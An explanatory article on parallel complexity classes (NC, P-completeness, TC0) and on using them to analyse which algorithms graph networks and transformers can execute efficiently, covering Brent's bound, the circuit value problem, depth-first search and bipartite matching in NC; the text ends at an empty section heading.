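# Computational Complexity Classes (NC and P-complete) as a Guide to What Neural Networks Can Execute Efficiently

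## What do "parallelisable" and "inherently sequential" mean?

Parallel complexity theory studies how much time many processors can save by working on a problem together. It developed in the 1970s alongside the better-known theory of NP-completeness, and it deals with problems that an ordinary computer already solves quickly. A large enough parallel machine can solve some of these, such as adding up a list or sorting it, in a tiny fraction of the time. For others, nobody has found a method much faster than taking one step after another, and most theorists suspect that none exists. The highly parallelisable problems form the class NC, and the hardest of the others are called P-complete.

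A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, also does many small computations at once, one layer after another. Researchers therefore use the classes to predict which tasks a network can do in few layers. How well this works is partly a question for experiments, but it depends first on what the classes measure, which plain addition is enough to show.

### Work, parallel time and Brent's bound

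One processor can add 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total, which takes 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 processors, each one adds a pair in the first round, which leaves 512 partial sums. In the next round, 256 processors add those in pairs. Each round halves the count, and since 1,024 is 2^10, a single number remains after ten rounds. This method still performs 1,023 additions (512 + 256 + 128 and so on down to 1), and it saves time only because so many of them happen at once.

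The work of an algorithm is the total number of elementary operations, summed over all processors. Here it is 1,023 for both methods. Parallel time is the number of steps the algorithm takes when it has as many processors as it can use, which is 10 for the tree and 1,023 for the running total. Zadeh and Santucci (2017), in *Distributed Algorithms and Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, draw an algorithm as a diagram with a dot for every operation and an arrow wherever one operation needs the result of another. Work is then the number of dots, and parallel time is the number of dots on the longest chain of arrows. If a programmer writes the sum as a loop with a running total, every dot is on one chain, so extra processors don't make it faster.

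So the loop is a sequential algorithm, but summation is not a sequential problem. "Inherently sequential" is a claim about a problem, namely that no algorithm for it, however clever, has a short longest chain. Intuition is a poor judge of such claims. Consider the addition of two very long numbers by the school method, right to left, where each column may receive a carry from the one before. The online text *Introduction to parallel & distributed algorithms* uses this as an example of a problem that looks inherently sequential and is not: p processors can add two n-digit numbers in O(n/p + log p) time. (O(...) means "at most a constant times", and logarithms here are to base 2.)

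Carries can be computed in parallel by first working out what each column does to an incoming carry. If a column's two digits sum to 10 or more, it produces a carry whether or not it receives one. If they sum to 8 or less, it never produces one. If they sum to exactly 9, it produces a carry only if it receives one. Two neighbouring columns form a block that behaves in one of the same three ways, and blocks can be combined in pairs, as in a tree, until one block covers the whole number. The same method works for any operation in which the grouping does not affect the result. Kuhn (2019), in *Algorithm Theory*, treats the general version, "prefix sums", as a basic building block of parallel algorithms. For example, it turns 3, 1, 7, 0, 4, 1, 6, 3 into the running totals 3, 4, 11, 11, 15, 16, 22, 25 without going through the list one number at a time.

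Nobody has unlimited processors, of course. What connects the ideal machine to a real one is Brent's theorem, which bounds the time with p processors from both sides:

work/p ≤ time with p processors ≤ work/p + parallel time

The left side holds because p processors do at most p operations per step. For the right side, we sort the operations into levels, so that each operation depends only on earlier levels. With p processors, a level with m operations takes m/p steps, rounded up, which is at most m/p + 1. Over all the levels, the m/p terms sum to work/p, and the 1s sum to the number of levels, which is the parallel time.

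With 16 processors and 1,024 numbers, the upper bound is 1,023/16 + 10, or about 74 steps. The levels actually take 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 steps, for a total of 67. The lower bound is 64.

The speedup depends on how the operations are divided among the processors. Virginia Tech's *Theory of Algorithms* (2014), another set of course notes, works the same case by "folding", which means designing the algorithm for 1,024 processors and then having each of the 16 real processors simulate 64 of them for all ten rounds. That takes 64 × 10 = 640 steps, less than a twofold gain over a single processor. Most of the simulated processors are idle after the first round or two, but the folded machine still spends steps simulating them. Brent's schedule skips those steps. Kuhn notes that the bound also shows that the tree needs only about n/log n processors. For 1,024 numbers, that is roughly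 100 processors and about 20 steps, or a fifth of the 512 processors the full tree uses and twice the time.

### Two descriptions of a parallel machine

To say anything about all possible algorithms, theorists have to fix what a parallel machine is. They mostly use two models.

The PRAM, or parallel random access machine, is the model closer to programming. It has as many numbered processors as the algorithm needs, each with some memory of its own, and a large shared memory. The processors run in lockstep. In each step, a processor may read a cell of shared memory, do a simple operation, and write to a cell. Versions differ over what happens when several processors access the same cell at once. A common compromise lets any number read it but only one write.

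No real machine gives thousands of processors access to any memory cell in a single step, and the Boolean circuit model does not assume this ability. A circuit is a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates joined by wires, with no memory and no loops. Each gate has at most two inputs. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Since a gate combines at most two signals, merging information from p sources takes a depth of at least log p, so the depth of a circuit accounts for communication.

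A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so an algorithm corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each input length. Without further restrictions, such a family can solve a problem that no computer can. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, the standard textbook on the subject, describe a family whose nth circuit ignores its input and outputs 1 if the nth computer program in some fixed list halts when run on its own text, and 0 otherwise. Each circuit is trivial, and the difficulty lies in choosing the circuits. The usual remedy is a condition called uniformity, which requires that a program using very little memory can print the circuit for any given n.

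With that condition in place, the same problems count as highly parallelisable in both models. Greenlaw and colleagues sketch how each model can simulate the other. A PRAM simulates a circuit by assigning one processor to each gate. Each processor repeatedly reads its gate's inputs from shared memory and writes back the output, and after as many rounds as the circuit has depth, the circuit's final outputs are correct. A circuit simulates a PRAM by using one block of gates per time step, which takes in the contents of memory and outputs the contents one step later. The circuit's depth is greater than the PRAM's running time by a factor of about log n. Parallel time on a PRAM thus corresponds to circuit depth, and processors correspond to gates operating in parallel.

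### From AC0 to P

The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most n raised to some fixed power, where n is the length of the input. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for the problems an ordinary computer can solve in practice.

NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in time polynomial in log n with a number of processors polynomial in n. Stephen Cook named it "Nick's Class" after his colleague Nick Pippenger, who had studied circuits of this kind. For an input of a million items, log n is about 20, so a running time of (log n)² is 400 steps, where a single processor would take a million or more. The definition allows polynomially many processors because running time cannot fall below total work divided by the number of processors, so reducing a polynomial running time to a few powers of log n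 requires that many.

Sorting shows how using many more processors can save time. Greenlaw and colleagues begin with the obvious method, in which each processor sorts a share of the list and the processors then merge the shares in pairs. One processor does the last merge alone, which takes about n steps, so adding processors beyond log n hardly helps. Their better method assigns a processor to every pair of items and makes all the comparisons in one step. Then, for each item, a tree of additions counts how many others it exceeds, which gives its position in the sorted list. With n² processors, this takes O(log n) time. For 1,024 items, that means about a million processors and something over ten steps, while a good sequential method makes around ten thousand comparisons. The parallel method does a hundred times as much total work or more, but sorting still qualifies for NC because the class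 limits running time and allows any polynomial number of processors.

NC is the union of a series of levels defined by circuit depth. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log n can solve, NC2 allows depth proportional to (log n)², and so on. Formally, these classes contain only yes-or-no problems, so a problem with a longer answer has to be split into yes-or-no questions, such as "is the fifth bit of the product a 1?"

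AC0 and TC0 lie below NC1 and use circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. These circuits need gates that can take any number of inputs, because otherwise the output could not depend on the whole input. AC0 has AND and OR gates, and TC0 adds gates that take a majority vote over their inputs. L and NL lie between NC1 and NC2 and are defined by memory instead of time. L contains the problems that one processor can solve with only about log n bits of working memory, enough to hold a few counters or mark a few places in the input. NL also lets the machine guess among several next steps, and the answer is yes if any sequence of guesses leads to a yes.

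| Class | What defines it | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size, AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Is there a 1 among n bits? |
| TC0 | the same, with majority gates as well | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | two-input gates, polynomial size, depth about log n | Is a given logical formula true for given values? |
| L | one processor, about log n bits of working memory | Does a path connect two points of a graph? |
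| NL | the same, with guessing | Does a path connect them if every edge is one-way? |
| NC2 | two-input gates, polynomial size, depth about (log n)² | Does a given matrix have rank k? |
| P | one processor, polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on given inputs? |

(A graph, in this field, is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them.)

Each class in the table contains the one above it:

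AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ NC2 ⊆ P

Most of these inclusions have short proofs. TC0 sits inside NC1 because two-input gates can count the 1s among n bits in depth about log n, and a majority vote is a count followed by a comparison. NC1 sits inside L because a single processor can evaluate a shallow circuit branch by branch, using only about one bit per level to remember its place. NL sits inside NC2 because a machine with log n bits of memory has only polynomially many possible states, so a circuit can build a table of which states can follow which in one step. Combining the table with itself covers two steps, and doing so again covers four. About log n rounds cover the entire run, and each round takes a circuit of depth about log n, so the total depth is about (log n)².

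Only the inclusion of AC0 in TC0 is known to be strict. Polynomial-size AC0 circuits cannot decide whether the number of 1s in the input is odd (the parity problem), but TC0 circuits can. A majority gate with some of its inputs fixed in advance tests whether at least k bits are 1, so one layer can run that test for every k at once, and the next layers check whether the largest k that passed is odd.

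The remaining separations in the chain are believed but unproven. A problem that separated any later pair of classes would have to lie outside TC0, and nobody has shown that any problem in P does. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still listed super-polynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits as a central open problem. As far as anyone has proved, constant-depth circuits with majority gates might be able to compute everything in P, which makes these classes a less certain guide.

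Showing that a problem is in NC is easier than showing that it isn't, because one good algorithm is enough, though finding one can still take decades. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reported that five authors had posted such an algorithm for bipartite matching. The task is to pair off n men and n women, if possible, given a list of who is willing to date whom. The problem is well known to be in P, but whether it is in NC had been open since the 1980s.

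### Reductions and P-completeness

Without proofs that particular problems have no fast parallel algorithm, theorists compare problems with one another using reductions. A reduction translates any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. A fast parallel algorithm for B would therefore yield one for A. If generations of experts have failed to find one for A, there is little reason to expect one for B.

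The most famous use of this reasoning concerns harder problems than any discussed so far. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains that finding 300 mutual friends on Facebook, colouring a map with three colours and tens of thousands of other problems all reduce to one another, so either all of them have a fast algorithm or none does. These are the NP-complete problems. P-completeness applies the same idea to easier problems, with "fast" now meaning fast in parallel.

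Because the problems being compared are all in P, the translation from A to B must itself be highly parallel, that is, computable within NC. A translation allowed polynomial time could solve the instance of A and output a trivial instance of B with the same answer. Every problem in P would then reduce to nearly every other, so a reduction would not show that B is at least as hard to parallelise as A.

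A problem is P-complete if it lies in P and every problem in P reduces to it by a highly parallel translation. Many such problems exist, although this is not obvious from the definition. The standard example is evaluating a given Boolean circuit on given inputs.

If somebody finds an NC algorithm for one P-complete problem, B, then all of P is in NC. To solve any other problem A in P, we translate its input into an instance of B, which takes time polynomial in log n, and run the new algorithm on the result. The instance of B may be longer than the original input, but only polynomially longer, say n³. The algorithm's time is polynomial in the logarithm of that length, and log(n³) is 3 log n. So the total time is still polynomial in log n and the number of processors is still polynomial in n, which means A is in NC.

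If even one problem in P lies outside NC, then every P-complete problem does, which makes the P-complete problems the natural candidates for being inherently sequential. Greenlaw and colleagues define an inherently sequential problem as one that is in P and has no highly parallel algorithm, and they add that nobody knows of a problem that provably fits the definition. In practice, people apply the term to the P-complete problems based on the conjecture that NC and P differ.

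### Layers, width and depth

A neural network computes on lists of numbers, called vectors. Most of its operations are weighted sums, each followed by a simple fixed function, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. A layer is one round of these operations, which takes in a set of vectors and produces a new set. The depth of a network is the number of layers it applies one after another, much like the depth of a circuit. Its width, in the comparison with parallel machines, is the number of positions or nodes that a layer updates at once, though machine-learning papers often use "width" for the length of each vector. A single pass is one run of the input through all the layers, with no intermediate output fed back in.

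A very common choice for the fixed function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let s be the number of 1s among some bits. Then ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k) equals 1 if s is at least k, and 0 otherwise. So two ReLUs can replace one of the counting gates in TC0, and as *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* points out, ReLU networks are at least as powerful as circuits built from such gates.

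A graph neural network takes a graph and keeps one vector for each node. In every layer, each node collects messages from its neighbours, combines them, and updates its own vector. All nodes do this at the same time and by the same rule. Information travels one edge per layer, so if 1,024 nodes are connected in a line, nothing at one end can affect the other end in fewer than 1,023 layers.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each position. Its characteristic operation is attention, in which each position computes how relevant every other position is to it (in a language model, every earlier position) and takes in an average of their vectors, weighted by relevance. Each layer consists of attention followed by a small calculation at each position. The first token can affect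 the thousandth within one layer, so distance hardly matters. The number of layers is fixed when the network is built, so a transformer with 40 layers uses all 40 whether it is adding ten numbers or ten thousand.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time. It keeps a single vector, its state, and after each token computes a new state from the old one and that token. A sequence of 1,024 tokens therefore takes 1,024 updates, each of which has to wait for the one before, like the loop with the running total.

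## Which problems are parallelisable, which are sequential, and what is proved?

A problem is P-complete only if every problem in P reduces to it. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that the circuit value problem, which is to evaluate a Boolean circuit on given inputs, is P-complete.

### The circuit value problem

A single processor can evaluate each gate after the gates that feed it, so the problem is in P. Many processors working in parallel need only one round per level, which is fast if the circuit is shallow. But for a circuit a thousand gates wide and a thousand levels deep, nobody knows a general method that needs far fewer than a thousand rounds.

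Width matters as well as depth. If only two signals pass from each level to the next, a level maps each of four input combinations to an output combination, and processors can merge neighbouring levels in pairs, as they merge the columns of a long addition. With a thousand signals there are 2^1000 combinations, too many to track.

Ladner's proof starts from an arbitrary problem A in P and a Turing machine that solves it in polynomial time. A Turing machine is a simple computer with a row of cells (the tape), each holding one symbol, and a head that is on one cell and in one of a few internal states. In each step, the head reads its cell, writes a symbol there, changes state and moves at most one cell. Turing machines are at most polynomially slower than ordinary computers, so they solve the same problems in polynomial time.

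Suppose the machine takes at most n² steps on inputs of length n. We can write its run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each tape cell. The head cannot travel more than n² cells, so about n² columns are enough. Each square records the symbol in one cell at one moment and, if the head is there, the head's state. If the machine has three symbols and five states, a square has 3 × 6 = 18 possible contents, since the head is either absent or in one of five states. Five bits can encode them.

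The content of a square depends only on the square directly above it and that square's left and right neighbours. If the head was on one of these three squares, the machine's rules determine the new content; otherwise, the symbol stays the same. So a small circuit with 15 input wires and 5 output wires can compute any square from the three above it, and the same circuit works everywhere in the grid, for every n.

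To build the big circuit, we put a copy of this block in every square, wire it to the three blocks above, and feed the input into the first row. If the machine leaves its answer in the first cell and then stops changing anything, the answer appears in the first block of the last row. For n = 100, the grid has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million blocks.

The translation is highly parallel, because each processor needs only its row and column numbers to write out its block and the block's wires. An NC algorithm for circuit value would therefore give an NC algorithm for any problem A in P. The translation does not speed up the original program, because the circuit has about as many levels as the machine had steps.

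Some restricted versions of the circuit value problem are just as hard. For example, a circuit without NOT gates can carry each signal on one wire and its opposite on another. Swapping the two wires then does the job of a NOT gate, and each AND gate on the signals is paired with an OR gate on their opposites. Other restrictions make the problem easy. If each gate feeds only one other gate, the circuit is a logical formula, and evaluating formulas is in NC1. If every gate is an XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, an input affects the output only if the number of paths between them is odd. Matrix multiplication can count paths in parallel, so this version is in NC2.

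### Linear programming and a table of standard problems

Once one problem is known to be P-complete, a single translation from it is enough to show that another problem in P is also P-complete. Linear programming, which businesses use for scheduling and transport, is one example. It asks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, often while maximising some total.

To turn a circuit into inequalities, we give each gate a variable y between 0 and 1. For a NOT gate with input a, we require y = 1 − a. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, we require y ≤ a, y ≤ b and y ≥ a + b − 1. For an OR gate, we require y ≥ a, y ≥ b and y ≤ a + b. If a = 1 and b = 0, the AND conditions are y ≤ 1, y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, so y must be 0. Once the circuit's inputs are fixed, each variable in turn must equal its gate's output. If we also require the output gate's variable to equal 1, the inequalities have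 a solution exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Each gate's inequalities involve only that gate and its inputs, so processors can write them all in parallel.

Much of the book by Greenlaw and colleagues catalogues problems that researchers have linked to circuit value by translations like this one. Proving that a problem is in NC instead requires a fast parallel algorithm, and the obvious algorithm is often a poor starting point. Gaussian elimination, the school method for the determinant, clears a matrix one column at a time, and each stage uses the numbers left by the one before. Csanky and later Berkowitz found fast parallel algorithms for the determinant by other methods, which Limaye and Husfeldt (2026), in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, describe as far from obvious.

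Omer Reingold proved in 2005 that connectivity in an undirected graph can be decided with logarithmic memory, which puts the problem in NC2. In a graph with one-way edges, two nodes belong to the same strongly connected component if each can reach the other. A parallel machine can find all such pairs by repeatedly combining reachability tables, the same method that shows NL is inside NC2. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 nodes.

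| Problem | Class | Source or method |
|---|---|---|
| Sort n items | NC | Greenlaw and colleagues: compare all pairs, then count |
| Are two nodes of an undirected graph connected? | NC (in L) | Reingold |
| Find the strongly connected components of a directed graph | NC | Combine the reachability table with itself |
| Compute the determinant of a matrix | NC | Csanky; Berkowitz |
| What does a given circuit output? | P-complete | Ladner |
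| Do given linear inequalities have a solution? | P-complete | Greenlaw and colleagues |
| Can a network of pipes with given capacities carry f units from one end to the other? (maximum flow) | P-complete | Greenlaw and colleagues |
| Do given rules of the form "if A and B, then C" lead to a given conclusion? | P-complete | Greenlaw and colleagues |
| Does a given context-free grammar generate a given string? | P-complete | Greenlaw and colleagues |

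A small change to a problem can move it from one half of the table to the other. The last problem is P-complete when the grammar is part of the input, but it is in NC2 for any fixed grammar. Maximum flow is P-complete when the capacities may be very large numbers written in binary. When the capacities are small, it reduces to bipartite matching, the task of pairing members of one group with members of another.

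### Depth-first search in a fixed order

Depth-first search explores a graph by always moving from the current node to a neighbour it has not yet visited. When there is none, it backs up to the most recent node that still has one. The search produces a tree in which each node's "parent" is the node from which the search reached it. Programmers use these trees to find cycles, components and orderings, and researchers have trained neural networks to build them.

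The hard version of the problem fixes the order in which the search tries neighbours, for instance lowest number first. In a graph with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 3–5, the search from node 1 goes to 2, 4, 3 and then 5, so the parent of 3 is 4. If we remove the edge 2–4, the search reaches a dead end at 2, backs up to 1 and goes on to 3. The parent of 3 is now 1, although the removed edge does not touch node 3. In a large graph, a choice near the start can change everything after it in the same way.

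John Reif proved in 1985 that this version is P-complete when the question is whether the search reaches node u before node v. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) covers both directed and undirected graphs, and the narrower question of which nodes are on the first path, meaning the path the search follows until it first gets stuck. That question is P-complete even if the graph can be drawn on a flat surface without edges crossing and no node has more than three neighbours.

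*Attention at Absolute Zero* shows that finding the tree is hard, as well as finding the order of visits. Given each node's parent, a parallel machine can find each node's lowest-numbered child and follow these children down from the start, jumping 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps ahead. The nodes it passes are exactly the first path, and finding that path is P-complete. A fast parallel algorithm for the parents would therefore put all of P in NC.

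### Depth-first search in any order

Many uses of depth-first search work with any depth-first tree. A rooted spanning tree of an undirected graph is a depth-first tree exactly when every edge of the graph joins a node to one of its ancestors in the tree. This condition does not depend on the order in which nodes are visited. In the five-node example, the tree with edges 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 4→2 qualifies because the only remaining edge, 1–2, joins node 2 to its ancestor 1. The tree with edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5 does not qualify because the edge 3–4 connects two separate branches.

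Aggarwal and Anderson found a fast parallel algorithm for this version in 1988, but it needs random numbers. It finds a path whose removal leaves pieces that each contain at most half of the nodes. Some further steps join the path to the starting node, so that the search can go down the path first. The pieces have no edges between one another, so processors can search them all at once, attaching each piece to the deepest node on the path that has an edge into it. The same procedure splits each piece again, and after about log n levels nothing is left.

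To find the path, the algorithm repeatedly joins many short paths into fewer, longer ones. It solves a matching problem to choose many non-intersecting connections at once. Apart from matching, the method needs about (log n)³ rounds, so whether any-order depth-first search is in NC depended on whether matching is.

Like depth-first search, the maximal independent set problem has a different complexity when a particular answer is required than when any valid answer will do. A maximal independent set is a set of nodes with no edges between them, to which no other node can be added without including an edge. Finding the set produced by going through the nodes in numerical order and adding each one that fits is P-complete, while finding any maximal independent set is in NC. *Improved Parallel Algorithms for EF1 Allocations* (2026), a paper on dividing goods fairly, uses deterministic parallel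 algorithms for finding any such set as a building block.

### Matching without random numbers

The textbook algorithms for bipartite matching look sequential. They enlarge a matching one pair at a time by finding a chain of swaps that makes room for one more person on each side, and the available chains depend on every earlier choice. After decades of work, the best parallel version of this approach still takes about n^(2/3) rounds.

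In 1979 László Lovász took a different approach, using the determinant. The willing pairs can be written as a table with a row for each person in one group, a column for each person in the other, and a 1 where the two are willing to pair up and a 0 elsewhere. Each way of pairing everyone off contributes one term to the determinant, with a plus or minus sign. If there is no complete pairing of willing partners, every term is zero and so is the determinant.

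The determinant can be 0 even when a complete pairing exists, because its terms can cancel. If two people on each side all accept one another, there are two complete pairings, but the determinant is 1·1 − 1·1 = 0. Replacing the 1s with random numbers, say 3, 5, 2 and 7, gives 3·7 − 5·2 = 11, and a nonzero result means that a complete pairing exists. Limaye and Husfeldt describe a version that uses random numbers between 1 and 100n and wrongly reports "no" with probability at most 1 in 100.

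RNC is the class of problems that have a fast parallel algorithm of this kind, which uses random numbers and is rarely wrong. A later randomised algorithm by Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani finds the pairs as well as deciding whether they exist. According to *Improved Parallel Algorithms for EF1 Allocations*, it takes (log n)² parallel time and m·n^3.5·(log n)² work for n nodes and m edges, up to constant factors. With 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges, that is about 100 rounds but some 3 × 10^16 operations, whereas a good sequential algorithm needs a few hundred thousand operations.

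Removing the random numbers took several more decades. Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf did so about ten years ago, but their algorithm needs roughly n^(log n) processors, which is more than the polynomial number NC allows. In June 2026, *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar and colleagues) reduced the number of processors to a polynomial.

The algorithm adds some extra columns to the table, replaces each 1 with a fixed block of numbers, and then tests whether the rows of the resulting large table are independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Parallel machines can test this in NC2. For three people on each side, each block has 75 rows and 28 columns, and the large table has 225 rows and 252 columns.

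If no complete pairing exists, the test fails because the rows cannot all be independent. By a classical theorem of Philip Hall, some set of people on one side then accepts fewer partners than it has members. Suppose all three people accept only two partners between them. The rows are then non-zero only in the 2 × 28 columns for those partners and the 6 × 28 extra columns, 224 in total, so at most 224 of the 225 rows can be independent. The harder half of the proof shows that the rows are independent whenever a complete pairing exists, and here the paper uses tools from the theory of error-correcting codes. Kopparty and Saraf (2026), in *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC*, confirm that the method both detects and finds pairings.

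Finding the pairs required a further step. The obvious method is sequential because it deletes possible pairs one at a time and tests again after each deletion. Chatterjee and colleagues instead assign weights to the edges, compute the largest total weight of any complete pairing, and use an older parallel method to recover the pairs from that. The weights must be at most polynomial in n, and the result covers only pairings between two separate groups. In a general graph, where anyone may pair with anyone, matching has an algorithm in RNC but no known algorithm in NC.

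The new theorem also puts depth-first search in any order in NC, at least for undirected graphs. Aggarwal and Anderson's method needs matchings with weights no larger than n, and Chatterjee and colleagues, citing a 1998 textbook by Karpinski and Rytter, list building a depth-first tree among the problems that reduce to bipartite matching by a highly parallel translation. The directed case is less certain. Aggarwal, Anderson and Kao gave a randomised algorithm for it after the undirected one, but the remark by Chatterjee and colleagues does not distinguish the two cases.

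The complexity theorist Eric Allender expects the result to have no effect on practical computing, but his comment under Limaye and Husfeldt's post helps explain the excitement about it. Most natural problems are complete for one of a handful of classes, such as L, NL, P or NP. Matching is one of the few not known to be complete for any such class, as is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

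### What remains unproved

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that NC differs from P, or that TC0 differs from NC1. NC is known to be smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, because every problem in NC can be solved with memory polynomial in log n, and some problems in PSPACE provably need much more. This does not separate NC from P, because the problems that provably need more may all lie outside P.

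The best direct evidence that NC differs from P is a theorem about a parallel machine that can add, multiply and compare numbers but cannot access their individual bits. Ketan Mulmuley proved in the late 1990s that this machine has no fast algorithm for maximum flow. Many known parallel algorithms, including those for the determinant, run on such a machine. The theorem does not rule out a fast parallel algorithm that uses the bits.

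The known methods for proving lower bounds on unrestricted circuits are very weak. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), no one has found an explicit function that provably needs more than a linear number of gates in a circuit of logarithmic depth. Leslie Valiant showed long ago that an explicit function of n inputs would qualify if three-level circuits of AND and OR gates needed more than about 2^(n/log log n) gates to compute it. For four decades, the best bound of this kind had an exponent of about √n, which a 2026 result by OpenAI improved. For a million inputs, the old exponent is about 1,000, while Valiant's result requires about 230,000.

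The question of whether TC0 equals NC1 has an equally simple test case, which is to find where the top card ends up after n successive shuffles of five cards. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this problem is NC1-complete, so TC0 equals NC1 exactly when constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve it. For depth d, the best lower bound on the number of wires is about n^(1 + 1/c^d), with c ≈ 2.41. With a million inputs and depth 5, that rules out circuits with fewer than about 1.2 million wires. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that the same bound with a sufficiently small c above 1 would separate the two classes, but nobody had proved such a bound by this summer.

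AI systems produced several of the year's other famous results in complexity theory. In October OpenAI released a large collection of proofs, including one that L = RL = BPL. RL and BPL are versions of L in which the machine may flip coins and is allowed a small chance of error, so the theorem means that randomness adds no power to machines with logarithmic memory. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reported that OpenAI had followed up with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The theorem changes little for parallel computing and adds no problems to NC, because theorists already knew that all three classes lie inside NC2. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to the release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which concerns the relation between NC and P or between TC0 and NC1.

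The other result, VP ≠ VNP, is about the permanent, which is the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to plus. For a table of 0s and 1s, the permanent is the number of complete pairings. Deciding whether a pairing exists is in NC, but counting the pairings seems far harder. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no circuit built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with polynomially many gates. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c > 0, and that OpenAI's gives a slightly smaller exponent.

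Theorists had sought a lower bound of this kind since the 1970s, but this one does not carry over to Boolean circuits, which can manipulate individual bits. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the Boolean counterpart would be a proof that polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)² cannot solve counting problems. Even that would leave NC versus P open, because no one expects the permanent to be in P.

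The algebraic analogy is also a poor guide to parallel time. Fortnow notes that any polynomial-size algebraic circuit for a family of polynomials in VP can be converted into one of depth about (log n)². Everything efficient in the algebraic setting is therefore also highly parallel, so the counterpart of NC = P is true there. The conversion depends on the polynomials having modest degree, and Boolean circuits have no comparable limit.

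## Why analyse a neural network as a parallel computer?

The theorems about NC and P-complete problems are proved for circuits and PRAMs, so they apply to a neural network only if its layers behave like parallel steps and its nodes like processors. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) argue in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* that graph networks behave this way, and conclude that anyone who wants a network to carry out an algorithm should pick a parallel one.

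Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to reproduce the steps of textbook algorithms. An ordinary sorting routine needs clean numbers as input, and the error signal that drives training cannot pass back through it. A network that has learned to sort has neither limitation, so engineers can place it inside a larger network and train the two together.

### Nodes, layers and capacity

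A graph neural network computes in the same way as a processor array, a classical model of a parallel machine. In a processor array, each processor has its own memory and fixed wires to other processors. At every tick of a common clock, it computes from its memory and the messages its neighbours sent at the previous tick, and it may then send messages of its own. The processors correspond to the network's nodes, the wires to its edges, and the ticks to its layers.

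Andreas Loukas made the correspondence precise in 2020, under certain assumptions. The number of nodes corresponds to the number of processors, and the network's depth corresponds to parallel time. The number of nodes times the depth is the network's capacity, which corresponds to processors times time. Loukas's theorems measure width by the length of the vector each node keeps, because he was interested in how much information neighbours can exchange, whereas Engelmayer and colleagues count nodes. Many graph networks also have a counterpart to a PRAM's shared memory, which is an extra vector for the whole graph. Every node can read this vector, and the network recomputes it from all the nodes in each layer.

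To estimate how much computation a neural network can do, Engelmayer and colleagues assume that each node performs one constant-time operation per layer, meaning an operation whose running time does not grow with the input, such as comparing two numbers. Under this assumption, a network's capacity is its number of nodes times its number of layers, and this must be at least the number of operations in the algorithm. A network with 64 nodes and 10 layers can perform 640 operations, so it can't execute an algorithm that needs 1,000.

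Let C(n) be the number of operations an algorithm performs on inputs of size n, and let c(n) be the capacity of a network that executes it. The node efficiency is

η = C(n)/c(n),

which is the share of the nodes' updates, over all the layers, that do something the algorithm calls for. Edge efficiency is the same idea applied to messages. An edge from node i to node j is active in a layer if the operation at j uses information that i held one layer earlier. If the graph has m edges, a(t) of them are active in layer t, and there are T layers, then the edge efficiency is the average of a(t)/m over the T layers, taken for whichever input of size n makes that average smallest.

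A sequential algorithm performs one operation at a time, so the network needs C(n) layers to execute it. All n nodes update in each layer, so the capacity is at least n·C(n) and the node efficiency is at most C(n)/(n·C(n)) = 1/n. With 64 nodes, 63 do no useful work in each layer. Each operation also reads only a fixed number of values, so only a few edges are active in each layer, and the edge efficiency is at most a constant times 1/m.

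A parallel algorithm that keeps n processors busy finishes the same C(n) operations in C(n)/n layers, so the capacity is C(n) and the node efficiency can be as high as 1. Each processor reads a few values per step, so up to a small multiple of n edges are active, and the edge efficiency can reach the order of n/m.

A single node cannot run the sequential algorithm on inputs of arbitrary size, because its vector has a fixed length and cannot store them. If it could, using one node would keep the depth the same and reduce the capacity by a factor of n. Networks for these tasks usually store one item of the input at each node, and nearly all of the nodes serve only as memory during a sequential algorithm.

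In an ordinary computer, unused memory keeps its contents without any computation. In a graph network, every node applies the same learned rule in every layer, even when it is idle. To preserve an idle node's vector, the rule must return it unchanged regardless of what the node's neighbours send, and small errors can build up over hundreds of layers. Some designers add gates that let a node keep its old vector, or feed the original input back in at every layer. Engelmayer and colleagues instead suggest choosing algorithms that leave fewer nodes idle.

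### Searching and sorting with 64 nodes

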